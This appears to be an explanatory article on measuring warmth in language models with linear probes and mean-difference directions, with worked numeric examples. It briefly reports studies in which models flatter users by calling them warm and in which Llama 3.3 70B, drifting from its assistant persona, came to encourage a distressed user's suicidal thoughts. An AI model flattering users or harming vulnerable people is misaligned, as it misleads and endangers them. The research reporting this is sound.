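# Detecting a persona trait such as warmth in a language model with linear probes and mean-difference directions

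## What a warmth direction is, and whose warmth it measures

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into long lists of numbers and compute the next word from them. Using weighted sums of these numbers, researchers can often tell whether a film review is favourable, or roughly where a city is. More recently, they have tried to detect personality traits the same way. To look for warmth, a researcher runs a model on warm and cold texts, compares the numbers, and finds a set of weights that gives the warm texts high scores and the cold ones low scores. That set of weights is a *warmth direction*, and people point to the score when they say that a model represents warmth. However, it can be unclear whose warmth the score measures, because a text, its writer, the character a chatbot is playing and the chatbot's usual manner can differ in warmth.

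### From a text to a single number

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that each step computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. The vector at a token's position is therefore the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. This running total is called the *residual stream*. Whatever one layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it.

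Attention in these models uses only the current and earlier text, so a reading depends on where in the text it is taken. In "Thanks for nothing" and "Thanks for everything", the vectors at "Thanks" are identical at every layer because the word that separates sarcasm from gratitude comes later. The reading also depends on the layer. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared messages in which users said they were feeling an emotion with messages in which users said they were not. At the emotion word, the early layers gave similar readings in both cases, but by the late layers the reading for the negated version had dropped to near zero.

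An *activation* is the vector that a researcher copies out at one chosen layer and position. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. No single coordinate of the residual stream need mean anything. One could rotate the whole space, and rotate the layers' weights to match, without changing what the model does, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Hence the interest in directions, which combine many coordinates at once. A direction *d* is a vector with as many coordinates as the activation *h*, usually scaled so that its own length is one. The *projection* of *h* on *d* is their dot product:

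*d · h = d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + … + dₙhₙ*

In an example with three coordinates instead of thousands, *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *h* = (2, 1, 5). The projection is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. The large third coordinate of *h* doesn't affect the result because its weight in *d* is zero. A projection of 2 doesn't mean much by itself, but it becomes informative when compared with the projections of other texts, such as 1 or 4, from the same model and layer.

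A text has many tokens and therefore many activations, so getting one number per text requires choosing which activations to use and whether to average them. For short stories, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activations from the fiftieth token onward, because they expected the emotion to be apparent by then. For chats, they often used only the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), averaged over all the tokens of a model's reply. Studies also differ in which part of the model they read. Deas and McKeown, in *Artificial Impressions* (2025), mainly used activations from the MLP, though they found similar trends in the residual stream.

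All this presumes that a concept like warmth lies along a direction in the first place. The presumption goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples: in at least two models the days of the week lie on a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, including directions for sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning. But a direction for sentiment is no evidence of a direction for warmth, and a finding in one model need not hold in the next. (Whether a model makes any use of a direction that researchers can find in it is a further matter.)

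One case in the survey shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on defining the feature correctly. Researchers trained a small model on records of Othello games and tried to read the state of the board from its activations. The model represented pieces by whose they were, so probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99% accuracy, while probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to 75%.

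### Warmth in psychology

Social psychologists define warmth more narrowly than most people do. In the stereotype content model, which Fiske and colleagues set out in *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002), people judge individuals and groups on two main dimensions. *Warmth* concerns whether someone means well, and *competence* concerns whether they can act on their intentions. Stereotypes often combine high warmth with low competence, which attracts pity, or high competence with low warmth, which attracts envy. A warmth direction should therefore score a kind but incompetent person above a brilliant snob, even where a reader would think better of the snob overall. A direction that only separates favourable descriptions from unfavourable ones will not reliably do that.

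Later work divided the warmth dimension. Leach, Ellemers and Barreto, in *Group virtue*, found that positive traits fell into three distinct factors, which they called morality, competence and sociability. Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016), in *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, called the broad dimension "communion" and split it into warmth (friendly, empathetic) and morality (fair, honest), so "warmth" in their model covers only half of the dimension it named in earlier work. Their data from 1,808 people in Asia, Australia, Europe and the United States supported the split. People's self-esteem was associated with how moral they thought they were, but not with how warm they thought they were.

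*Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) uses warmth as the broad term and divides it into trust and sociability. Annotators rated 1,633 pairs of a sentence and a target (a politician or a social group) on scales from −3 to +3. The two ratings can differ for the same sentence. A post beginning "Could all those who believe in a god please leave" got −3 for the sociability of religious people and 0 for their trustworthiness. A researcher who builds a direction from friendly and unfriendly sentences has sampled sociability but may not have sampled trust, since friendly people can be untrustworthy.

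### Four things the direction might track

The annotators in that study rated the person being discussed, not whoever wrote the post. There are more possibilities in a conversation with a chatbot, where a direction that researchers label "warmth" could be tracking any of at least four things.

A warmth direction could track warm wording in the text the model is reading. The wording of "We hugged on the doorstep like old friends" is warm whether the sentence appears in a novel, appears in a begging letter, or is said by someone making fun of it. In this case, the score would measure the passage's vocabulary and tone rather than anyone's character.

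A warmth direction could track the warmth that the model attributes to the user, which is what Deas and McKeown set out to measure. They had models write messages from users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", and then trained probes to recover the traits from the activations. One message from a warm user reads "I'm new to personal finance and trying to create a budget", followed by a polite request for help. It contains hardly any warm words, but it is warm because of the sort of person who would write that way. In its cold counterpart, a customer says that they are paying for the service and expect perfect answers. Deas and McKeown call "impression" an analogy. Saying that a model attributes warmth to a user means here only that a probe can predict the user's label from the activations.

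A third candidate is the persona that a prompt assigns. For example, the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation, could be "You are a kindly village doctor who greets every patient by name." *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes directions for empathy, sociality and six other traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. For each trait, the researchers wrote one system prompt that called for it and another that called for its opposite, then subtracted the average activations under the second from those under the first. Lu and colleagues applied a similar method to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, with 1,200 replies for each. Such a direction measures how far a model is playing a part on instruction. A model that follows both prompts well will show a wide gap between the two averages, however it behaves without such prompts.

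Even a successful intervention may not show whose warmth a direction measures. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) describes how changing one internal coordinate of Qwen3.5-4B altered the warmth and distance of its replies. The effect was larger under a fixed character prompt than on ordinary assistant tasks, and the paper presents its persona labels as descriptions of the replies' style.

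Last, the direction could track a lasting disposition of the model. A reply like "That sounds maddening; paste the error here and we'll sort it out" is evidence of a disposition if the model answers that way over thousands of conversations, with rude users as well as polite ones, and with no prompt asking for kindness. Lu and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They ran three models with neutral system prompts or none, averaged the activations over the replies, and compared the result with directions for 240 traits. For Llama 3.3 70B the nearest traits included patient, diplomatic, generous and supportive; for Google's Gemma 2 27B they included calm, methodical and conscientious. These traits describe each model's default manner, and the difference between the models fits the idea of a character. But Lu and colleagues also conclude that training ties a model only loosely to its default.

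### How far the four come apart inside a model

The best evidence on whose feeling a direction measures comes from work on emotions, which are closely related to warmth. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each speaker a random emotion, so an excited human might be talking to a melancholy assistant. They derived one direction for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. The two were nearly orthogonal, so a direction built for one measures the other poorly.

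Neither direction was specific to the human or the assistant. The direction for the present speaker was much the same whether the user or the assistant was speaking, and it remained when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". The same direction therefore measures the user's emotion on the user's words and the assistant's emotion on the assistant's words. If warmth works the same way, averaging over a whole transcript mixes the user's and the assistant's warmth into one number.

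The closest match to warmth among the 171 emotions is "loving". On eight test messages, including a complaint that the last answer had been useless, the "loving" reading rose substantially between the end of the user's message and the colon before the reply. This rise need not reflect a lasting warm disposition. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state, one that would be readable at every token whether or not the emotion mattered at that moment, and did not find it. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion was sometimes hidden or irrelevant. On held-out dialogues, it picked the right emotion out of fifteen between 39 and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on natural documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspected that the classifier had learned quirks of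 its training data. The readings they did find were local, rising where an emotion was relevant to the upcoming words. A model could be reliably warm in this way, responding kindly whenever the occasion arises, without having a constant level of warmth that a probe could measure.

In smaller models too, the emotion in a reply can differ from the emotion in the user's message. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B rarely echoed a user's anger or disgust, and that a one-line system prompt ("You are very emotional.") could greatly shift the emotional style of their replies. A model can represent an emotion in its input without expressing it in its output, so a probe for one does not necessarily measure the other.

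You can't tell from a probe's score which of the four candidates it measures. Suppose a researcher tells a model to be kind in half of its replies and curt in the other half, and finds a direction that separates the two halves perfectly. Every kind reply has warm wording and also comes from a warm persona, so the direction could be measuring either one. A model whose default manner is cold could also produce a perfect score. Telling the candidates apart requires texts in which they differ, such as a hostile user quoting a love letter or a gruff character giving patient help.

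### Why people want the measurement

Deas and McKeown also tested whether models could judge warmth when asked directly. They gave three models the warm and cold messages and asked each for its impression of "me", the user. The answers on warmth were right 48 to 52% of the time, which is about chance, because the models strongly tended to call the user warm. When the question was about the author of a text, with no suggestion that the author was the one asking, accuracy on warmth rose to between 62 and 81%. Linear probes on the same models' activations reached 80 to 90%, so the activations contained information about warmth that the models' answers to users did not reflect. Versions of the models without instruction-tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, did not always show the same tendency to flatter, so it may come from that training.

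These figures concern the user's warmth, and they do not show that models describe their own character equally badly. That would not be very surprising, though, since a chatbot that tends to speak well of its user may also tend to speak well of itself. This possibility is reason enough to want a measurement that does not rely on the model's self-description.

A projection also takes little compute. Once the model has processed a text, the calculation requires only one multiplication per coordinate and some addition, with no second model as judge, so one can compute it at every turn of a conversation. Lu and colleagues did so with a direction that runs from the average of their role-played characters to the default assistant. In one long exchange between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress, the projection moved away from the default assistant over successive turns, and by the end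 the model was encouraging suicidal thoughts. A developer who has trained a chatbot to be friendlier, possibly with side effects, would want a similar measure of warmth.

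## From contrastive sentences to a mean-difference direction

A warmth direction takes a few lines of code to compute. Most of the decisions come earlier, when a researcher chooses the warm and cold texts and where in the model to read their activations. The resulting direction reflects every average difference between the two groups of activations, including those the researcher didn't intend.

### Choosing the texts

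The two groups of texts make up the *contrastive set*. A researcher can fill it with sentences that people wrote for their own reasons, such as the social media posts in the dataset from Ayesh and colleagues. Posts that present their target as sociable would go in one group, and posts that present it as unsociable in the other. The wording is real and the labels come from people, but nothing else is held fixed between the groups. Hillary Clinton is the target in 38% of the dataset and Donald Trump in 25%, so if one of them attracts more of the cold posts, the direction will partly separate talk about Clinton from talk about Trump. The labels are also noisy. When Ayesh and colleagues randomly split the ratings into halves, the averages of the two halves correlated at 0.76 for trust and 0.68 for sociability. Some posts appear twice with different targets. For example, a post in favour of Trump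 may also mention Barack Obama, and the two men can get opposite ratings. The model's activations for the post would be the same both times unless the researcher added words that name the target.

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, built directions from natural text of this kind. They used posts by people seeking emotional support and the replies to them. Each reply had a score from 0 to 2 on each of three parts of empathy: reacting to the person's feelings, interpreting their situation, and exploring it with questions. For each part, they took 100 replies that scored at least 1 and 100 that scored 0. They did not match the two groups by post, so the high-scoring replies may answer different sorts of posts from the low-scoring ones.

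The three directions differed. A common way to compare two directions is their cosine, which is their dot product once both are scaled to length one. A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. In all three models that Ha and colleagues tested, the cosine between the directions for interpreting and exploring was around −0.5. Putting all the "empathetic" replies into one group would have produced a blend of the three directions that depended on how many replies of each kind the group contained. The same could happen with warmth if half the warm texts show friendliness and the other half show honesty.

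Matched pairs give a researcher more control. "When the new neighbour knocked, Ruth asked her in" and "When the new neighbour knocked, Ruth sent her away" have the same topic, people, tense and length. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses even stricter pairs to study traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each pair is a multiple-choice question with "A" added at the end of one copy and "B" at the end of the other, so the two texts differ in one letter. The activations always separate by letter, so if the sycophantic answer were always A, the direction would include the difference between the letters. Making it A in half the questions and B in the other half cancels that difference.

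Small mismatches matter most at the start of a text. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares "The hot dog was" with "the hot dog was". The capital letter alone produced a difference of length 40 at layer 20, while the intended difference in meaning had a length of 68. This happens because of the letter's position, so any other difference in the first token would have a similar effect. A warm sentence that begins with "Thanks" and a cold one that begins with "No" therefore make a poor pair.

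Even carefully matched prompts can differ in unintended ways. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared 50 questions about invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") with 50 matched questions about real ones. The mean-difference direction separated the two sets perfectly, but the words it promoted had no clear pattern, and the researchers concluded that it had captured differences in how the prompts were built. Ruth's two sentences have a similar problem, because being asked in is also a nicer event than being sent away.

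Writing thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so many researchers have a model write the texts. Deas and McKeown combined 131 words for warmth or coldness with 104 words for competence or incompetence, in both orders, and also used each word alone. Ten messages for each combination or single word made 274,830 messages per model. Every warm or cold word appears with both "brilliant" and "unintelligent", so competence is about equally common in the warm and cold messages. The pairing doesn't control topic, because the model generates whatever a friendly or cold user might ask about. The warm messages were also 16 to 31% longer on average, depending on the model. The words cover both sociability and morality, so "boring" and "evil" both count as cold. Four annotators checked the texts by judging which of two messages with the same competence word was warmer. Their agreement with the intended labels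 was 0.75 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The choice of an opposite also shapes the direction. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo write 50 pairs of responses to five scenarios, such as one where a player can either collect coins or help someone who is being harassed. Cadile instructed them to prioritise human wellbeing in one response of each pair and task efficiency in the other, then ran the responses through smaller models. This set treats efficiency as the opposite of empathy, and using cruelty instead could have given a different direction.

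Another approach is to have the model under study answer the same questions under opposite system prompts. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used 20 to 24 questions for each of four traits. The questions for the happy and sad contrast included neutral ones such as "What is photosynthesis, in simple terms?" The question stays the same, but anything the instruction affects can vary. The happy prompt specified a "clearly HAPPY, warm, optimistic tone", and the sad prompt prohibited exclamation marks. The resulting happiness direction therefore includes some warmth and perhaps some punctuation. A researcher who wanted warmth without cheerfulness would need a different prompt, perhaps one about a nurse comforting a dying patient.

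Researchers can automate most of this. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) uses five pairs of system prompts for each trait, with one prompt in each pair to bring the trait out and the other to suppress it. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which makes 200 answers. Using five wordings reduces the influence of any one of them. A language model can also write the prompts, as GPT-5 did for two of the paper's six traits. Izawa and colleagues call the suppressing prompts "neutral". The choice between neutral and cold prompts matters because warm minus neutral isolates what warmth adds to ordinary text, whereas warm minus cold also includes whatever hostility adds.

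### Choosing the position

Many studies use only the activation at a text's last token. The usual reason, given in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), is that attention lets this activation contain information from everything before it. But the activation also reflects the last token itself. Ha and colleagues use the activation at the final token of each reply. Replies that score high for exploring contain questions, so many presumably end with a question mark, and the direction may partly reflect that punctuation.

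A fixed ending solves this problem. *Representation Engineering* (2023) describes a template that opens with "Consider the amount of", followed by a concept and the text, and closes with an unfinished sentence about the amount. Every prompt then ends on the same word, just before the model would state the amount. On a task about how desirable situations are, this final position gave high accuracy in the middle and later layers. The token "happiness" also gave high accuracy, but only in the middle layers.

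However, asking the model about a trait can change the reading. Martorell and Bianchi took readings along their directions at the start of a model's reply, once after an ordinary user message and once after a request to rate its own state. The request shifted the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much, so the shift had little to do with feelings. Readings taken after a question are not comparable with readings taken during ordinary conversation.

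When a model is playing a character, its activations can be taken from at least three places, and Frising and Balcells (2025) tried all three in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B descriptions of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and had it answer ten questions as each character. The average over the prompt mostly reflects the description, which the model is only reading. The last token of the prompt reflects the model's state just before it starts to answer, and the average over the answer reflects what it wrote in character.

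For a given trait, the directions from these three positions were similar but not identical. When the researchers added them to the model's activations to change its choices on a questionnaire, the direction from the prompt average worked most reliably, and the one from the last token failed. The average over the answer is the natural choice for measuring how warmly a model writes, because the other two can reflect a warm instruction that the model then ignores.

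Averaging activations over tokens gives a steadier result, but it can also shrink the difference between warm and cold sentences. Suppose two matched sentences have ten tokens each and differ only in the last three. The first seven activations are identical, so the difference between the ten-token averages is only three tenths of the difference between the averages over the last three. After scaling to length one, the direction is the same as the one from averaging over just those three. But the gap between warm and cold scores is much smaller, while the subject matter of the first seven tokens still makes the scores vary from one pair to the next.

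### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually calculate a direction at many layers and then pick one. Izawa and colleagues found that their directions changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply at one layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B), and then stayed about the same. A direction calculated at a layer before the turn would be of little use after it. In Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the model. For refusal, the separation was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

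The size of the gap between the two groups is a poor guide to the best layer, because the numbers in the residual stream tend to grow as layers add to it. In Cadile's results for the small model Phi-3, the gap between the average empathic and non-empathic scores rose from 2.6 at layer 8 to 35.8 at layer 24. But between layers 12 and 24, the spread within each group grew by a larger factor than the gap did, so the AUC, which is the chance that a random empathic text scores higher than a random non-empathic one, was highest at layer 12 (1.00) and slightly lower at layer 24 (0.96).

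Martorell and Bianchi chose the layer with the largest gap relative to the spread, using 40 texts that they had not used to build the direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 9 for happiness and layer 18 for interest, so the best layer depended on the trait. They note that the score at the chosen layer is optimistic because they used the same texts to choose the layer and to score it. Ha and colleagues instead added each direction to the model at every fourth layer and chose layer 15, where all three directions had the intended effect in all three models. Adding a direction may have the most effect at a different layer from the one where the trait is easiest to read.

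### The formula and a worked example

Once there is one activation per text, the rest is simple. Call the average activation of the warm texts *w̄* and that of the cold texts *c̄*. Their difference is

*v = w̄ − c̄*

and dividing *v* by its own length gives the mean-difference direction:

*d = v / ‖v‖*

To classify a new text, one also needs a threshold. The usual choice is midway between the projections of the two averages:

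*t = (d · w̄ + d · c̄) / 2*

A text with activation *h* counts as warm if *d · h* is greater than *t*. Setting *t* at the midpoint between the two groups' mean scores works well when the groups have a similar spread. A researcher who expects few warm texts might set it higher.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Three warm texts give (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0), and three cold texts give (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0). The warm average is (3, 1) and the cold average is (1, 1), so the difference is (2, 0). Dividing it by its length, 2, gives the direction (1, 0). The averages project to 3 and 1, so the threshold is their midpoint, 2. A new text at (2.5, 5) projects to 2.5, so it counts as warm.

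The second coordinate of the new text is 5, but no text in the original set went above 2, and the score doesn't reflect this difference. The rule also can't separate the warm text at (2, 2) from the cold text at (2, 0), because both project to exactly 2. The two coordinates add up to 4 in every warm text and 2 in every cold text, so a direction that weighted both equally would separate all six. A trained probe can find that direction, but the mean difference is a different direction because it depends only on the averages.

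The formula also leaves the zero point arbitrary. Suppose the first coordinate of every activation in the example were 10 lower. The direction would still be (1, 0), but the averages would project to −7 and −9, and the threshold would be −8. Every warm text would have a negative score. Cadile found negative scores for all 12 responses in a set, with the more empathic ones less negative, and took this to suggest that the direction measured "absence of task focus" rather than empathy. That may be true, since the contrastive set used efficiency as the opposite of empathy, but the negative signs are not evidence for it.

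### What pairing does and doesn't do

If the texts come in *n* complete pairs, a researcher can subtract within each pair and average the results, as Panickssery and colleagues do, or average each group first and then subtract. The answer is the same, because the order of adding and subtracting makes no difference:

*(1/n) Σ (wᵢ − cᵢ) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ − (1/n) Σ cᵢ*

In the example, pairing the texts in the order given yields a difference of (2, 0) for every pair. Pairing the warm texts with the second, third and first cold texts instead yields (3, −1), (0, 2) and (3, −1). The average is (2, 0) both times, so once the texts exist, the choice of pairs doesn't affect the mean difference.

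Pairing helps earlier, when the researcher writes the texts. If we treat each activation as the sum of one part for the topic, one for warmth and one for everything else, then subtracting the activations of two texts about neighbours cancels the part for neighbours. Two unpaired groups would work equally well if they covered the same topics in the same proportions, but complete pairs guarantee this balance. It can be lost when a text is missing, for example because the model refused to answer. Without the cold text at (2, 0), the difference between the group averages becomes (2.5, −0.5), whereas the two remaining pairs still give (2, 0). It is therefore better to drop the missing text's partner too.

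Pairing does not remove the effect of a feature that changes along with warmth. If the warm sentence in every pair is longer, the mean difference will reflect length as well as warmth.

Pairs matter more for methods that use each pair's difference separately. *Representation Engineering*, which appeared in October 2023 and helped popularize this kind of research, lists the difference between group averages as one option but mainly uses principal component analysis. This finds the first principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If the pairs are alike except for the concept, their differences should vary mostly along the concept's direction. In December 2023, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which uses the plain average of the differences. They cite earlier research on sentiment in which the two approaches gave similar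 results.

That agreement depends on the texts. Frising and Balcells also computed the directions of greatest variation in their activations without using the trait scores, and these were almost at right angles to the trait directions they had fitted at the last token. In loosely matched texts, the greatest variation may be unrelated to the trait.

### How many texts are enough

An earlier method, activation addition, used the difference between two prompts. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, but *Representation Engineering* reports that between 5 and 128 texts are typically effective. Both can be right, because it takes fewer texts to tell two groups apart than to estimate the direction between them accurately.

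The random error in an average of *n* texts shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving the error takes four times as many texts. But each of the thousands of coordinates contributes its own error. Suppose a model has 4,096 coordinates, each varying independently from text to text with a standard deviation of 1, and the true difference between warm and cold has a length of 10. With *n* texts in each group, the error in the difference has a typical length of √(2 × 4,096 / *n*). The table shows the consequences.

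| Texts per group | Typical length of the error | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.2 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

With 20 texts per group, the error is twice as long as the difference. The averages for new warm and cold texts would still be 4.4 standard deviations apart along the estimated direction, which is enough to classify nearly all of them correctly. But a direction estimated from 20 other texts per group would have a cosine of only 0.20 with the first. Real activations don't vary independently in each coordinate, so the actual numbers will differ. Still, a direction can classify well without being accurate, and a low cosine between two directions from small sets may be due to noise. Researchers can check for this by splitting the texts in half, calculating a direction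 from each half, and comparing the two.

The number of texts can also overstate how much independent evidence there is. The 200 answers in the automated procedure come from 20 questions, and Cadile's 35 training pairs come from five scenarios. More answers to the same questions would average out chance variation in wording, but the direction would still depend on those questions. Adding texts also doesn't remove a bias that all of them share.

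### Removing what neutral text contains

Activations vary for reasons unrelated to the trait, such as whether a text is a list or a story. If the warm and cold groups differ slightly in these respects, the direction will contain some of that variation. One remedy is to collect activations from neutral texts, find their main principal components, and remove the direction's projection onto them. Sofroniew and colleagues cleaned their emotion directions this way. Researchers commonly remove enough components to account for about half of the variation in the neutral activations.

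For a single component *u* of length one, the cleaned difference is

*v′ = v − (u · v) u*

and with several components, one subtracts each in the same way. In the example, *v* was (2, 0). Suppose that neutral texts vary mainly along *u* = (0.6, 0.8). Then *u · v* is 1.2, and the cleaned difference is (2, 0) − (0.72, 0.96) = (1.28, −0.96). This has a length of 1.6, so the new direction is (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to *u*. Texts that differ only along *u* now all get the same score.

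The gap between the average warm and cold scores has fallen from 2 to 1.6. Cleaning can never widen this gap, so it helps only if it reduces the spread of the scores more than it reduces the gap. In the example it makes the scores less accurate, because the warm text at (2, 2) now scores 0.4, below the cold text at (2, 0), which scores 1.6. The result depends on which texts count as neutral. Emails without strong emotion still range from friendly to curt, so one of the main components of a collection of them may be partly warmth, and subtracting it would remove some of the warmth the researcher wants to measure.

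Martorell and Bianchi handle unwanted variation differently. They divide each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance within the two groups, then scale the result to length one. They needed this correction for Google's Gemma 3 models, where a single coordinate accounts for a large share of all the variation. A chance gap in that coordinate can outweigh all the others in a plain mean difference. Without the correction, the separation between the two groups disappeared or reversed across ranges of layers. The corrected direction gives more weight to coordinates that are consistent within each group, which makes it somewhat closer to a trained probe.

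## How a trained probe differs from the mean difference

In the six-text example, the mean-difference direction gave a warm text and a cold text the same score because it depends only on the two groups' averages. Several other methods also use the spread of the texts around each group's average, and often find a different direction in the same activations.

### Other ways to get a direction

The most common trained probe is *logistic regression*. It scores a text with activation *h* as *β · h + b*, where *β* is a vector of weights and *b* is a constant, and converts the score into a probability that the text is warm. If *y* is 1 for warm texts and −1 for cold ones, training looks for the *β* and *b* that minimise

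*(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(β · hᵢ + b))) + λ‖β‖²*

The first term is large when texts fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The second term penalizes large weights, with a strength *λ* that the researcher chooses.

The penalty matters because activations usually have more coordinates than the researcher has texts. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, studied two groups of points with bell-shaped spreads. Once the coordinates outnumber the points by more than two, a weighted sum can almost certainly fit every label exactly. Without a penalty, larger weights then always reduce the loss, so the weights keep growing while their direction settles on the *maximum-margin separator*, which leaves the widest possible gap between the nearest points of the two groups. A very strong penalty keeps the weights so small that every text gets a probability near one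 half and affects the weights equally. Warm texts add their activations and cold texts subtract theirs, so if the groups are the same size, the result is the mean-difference direction. Changing *λ* moves the probe between these extremes.

*Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) uses a formula instead of a search. Let *v* be the difference between the warm and cold averages, as before, and let *S* be the covariance matrix within the groups. The diagonal of *S* contains the variance of each coordinate around its group's average, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. The LDA direction is

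*β = S⁻¹ v*

Multiplying by the inverse of *S* gives less weight to directions in which texts in the same group differ a lot. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the result is the mean-difference direction if the two groups have the same covariance and are equally spread in all directions.

The correction that Martorell and Bianchi needed for the Gemma models is a simpler version of this, with *sⱼ²* for the variance of coordinate *j*:

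*βⱼ = vⱼ / sⱼ²*

This is LDA with every entry off the diagonal of *S* set to zero. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, the full matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate, while the diagonal has only 4,096. Martorell and Bianchi had 20 to 24 replies for each pole of a trait, enough to estimate each variance roughly but far too few to estimate the full matrix.

A researcher with graded scores instead of two labels can use *linear regression*. Frising and Balcells had scores for 406 characters on five personality traits, and for each trait they fitted *β · h + b* to the scores by least squares. Regression uses the characters in the middle of the scale, whom a warm–cold split would have to leave out or force into a group. Before fitting, Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, which made the directions more stable. However, the questionnaire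 has ten five-point items per trait, so there can be at most 41 different scores and 41 averages. Each activation has 8,192 coordinates, so many different directions would fit those averages perfectly. With only two scores, one for warm and one for cold, least squares gives the same direction as LDA.

The *first principal component* doesn't use labels. *SteeringSafety* (2025) describes a version that uses the pooled activations of both groups. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes another that takes the difference within each matched pair, subtracts the average difference from each, and then finds the direction of greatest variation. The average difference is the mean difference, so subtracting it removes what the simpler method measures. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which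 every pair differs by the same vector. Averaging the differences recovers that vector exactly, and a classifier may come close to it, but centring leaves nothing for a principal component to find. Random pairing can avoid this problem because some differences are then warm minus cold and others cold minus warm, so the shift between the groups counts as variation. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so one needs some labelled texts to tell which end is warm.

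### A worked example

Suppose the warm and cold averages are still (3, 1) and (1, 1), so the mean difference is (2, 0). Now replace the six texts with two large groups of equal size, each with a bell-shaped spread and the covariance matrix

*S = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]*

Each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the two tend to rise and fall together. For example, longer texts might have higher values on both coordinates, with warm and cold texts equally long on average.

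The mean-difference direction is (1, 0), so a text's score is its first coordinate. The group averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation within each group is 1, so the effect size (Cohen's *d*, the gap divided by the standard deviation) is 2. A threshold halfway between the averages is one standard deviation from each, and classifying texts with it gives the correct label 84% of the time.

For LDA, the inverse of *S* is

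*S⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]*

and multiplying it by (2, 0) gives (5.56, −4.44), which points the same way as (1, −0.8). Along (1, −0.8) the averages are still 2 apart. The variance within a group is

*1² × 1 + (−0.8)² × 1 + 2 × 1 × (−0.8) × 0.8 = 0.36*

so the standard deviation is only 0.6. The effect size is 2 / 0.6 = 3.33, and accuracy rises to 95%. The cosine between the two directions is 1/√1.64 = 0.78, which means that they are 39 degrees apart.

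The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so it is useless by itself for telling warm from cold. But LDA gives it a weight almost as large as the first coordinate's, because it shows how much of a high first coordinate is due to length. For example, a text at (2.5, 2.5) has a first coordinate above the threshold of 2, so the mean-difference rule labels it warm. But its second coordinate is 1.5 above average, which suggests a long text whose first coordinate would be high regardless of warmth. Its LDA score is 2.5 − 0.8 × 2.5 = 0.5, below the threshold of 1.2, and the odds are about 49 to 1 that the text is cold.

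| Method | Direction | Effect size | Accuracy | Angle from mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 84% | 0° |
| Variance-scaled mean difference | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 84% | 0° |
| LDA | (1, −0.8) | 3.33 | 95% | 39° |
| First principal component, pooled | (0.87, 0.48) | 1.35 | 75% | 29°, on the other side |

Dividing by the variances changes nothing here because both are 1. It can correct for a coordinate that varies too much, but not for two coordinates that vary together. The principal component is tilted towards the length direction because length accounts for much of the variation.

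### Why logistic regression tilts

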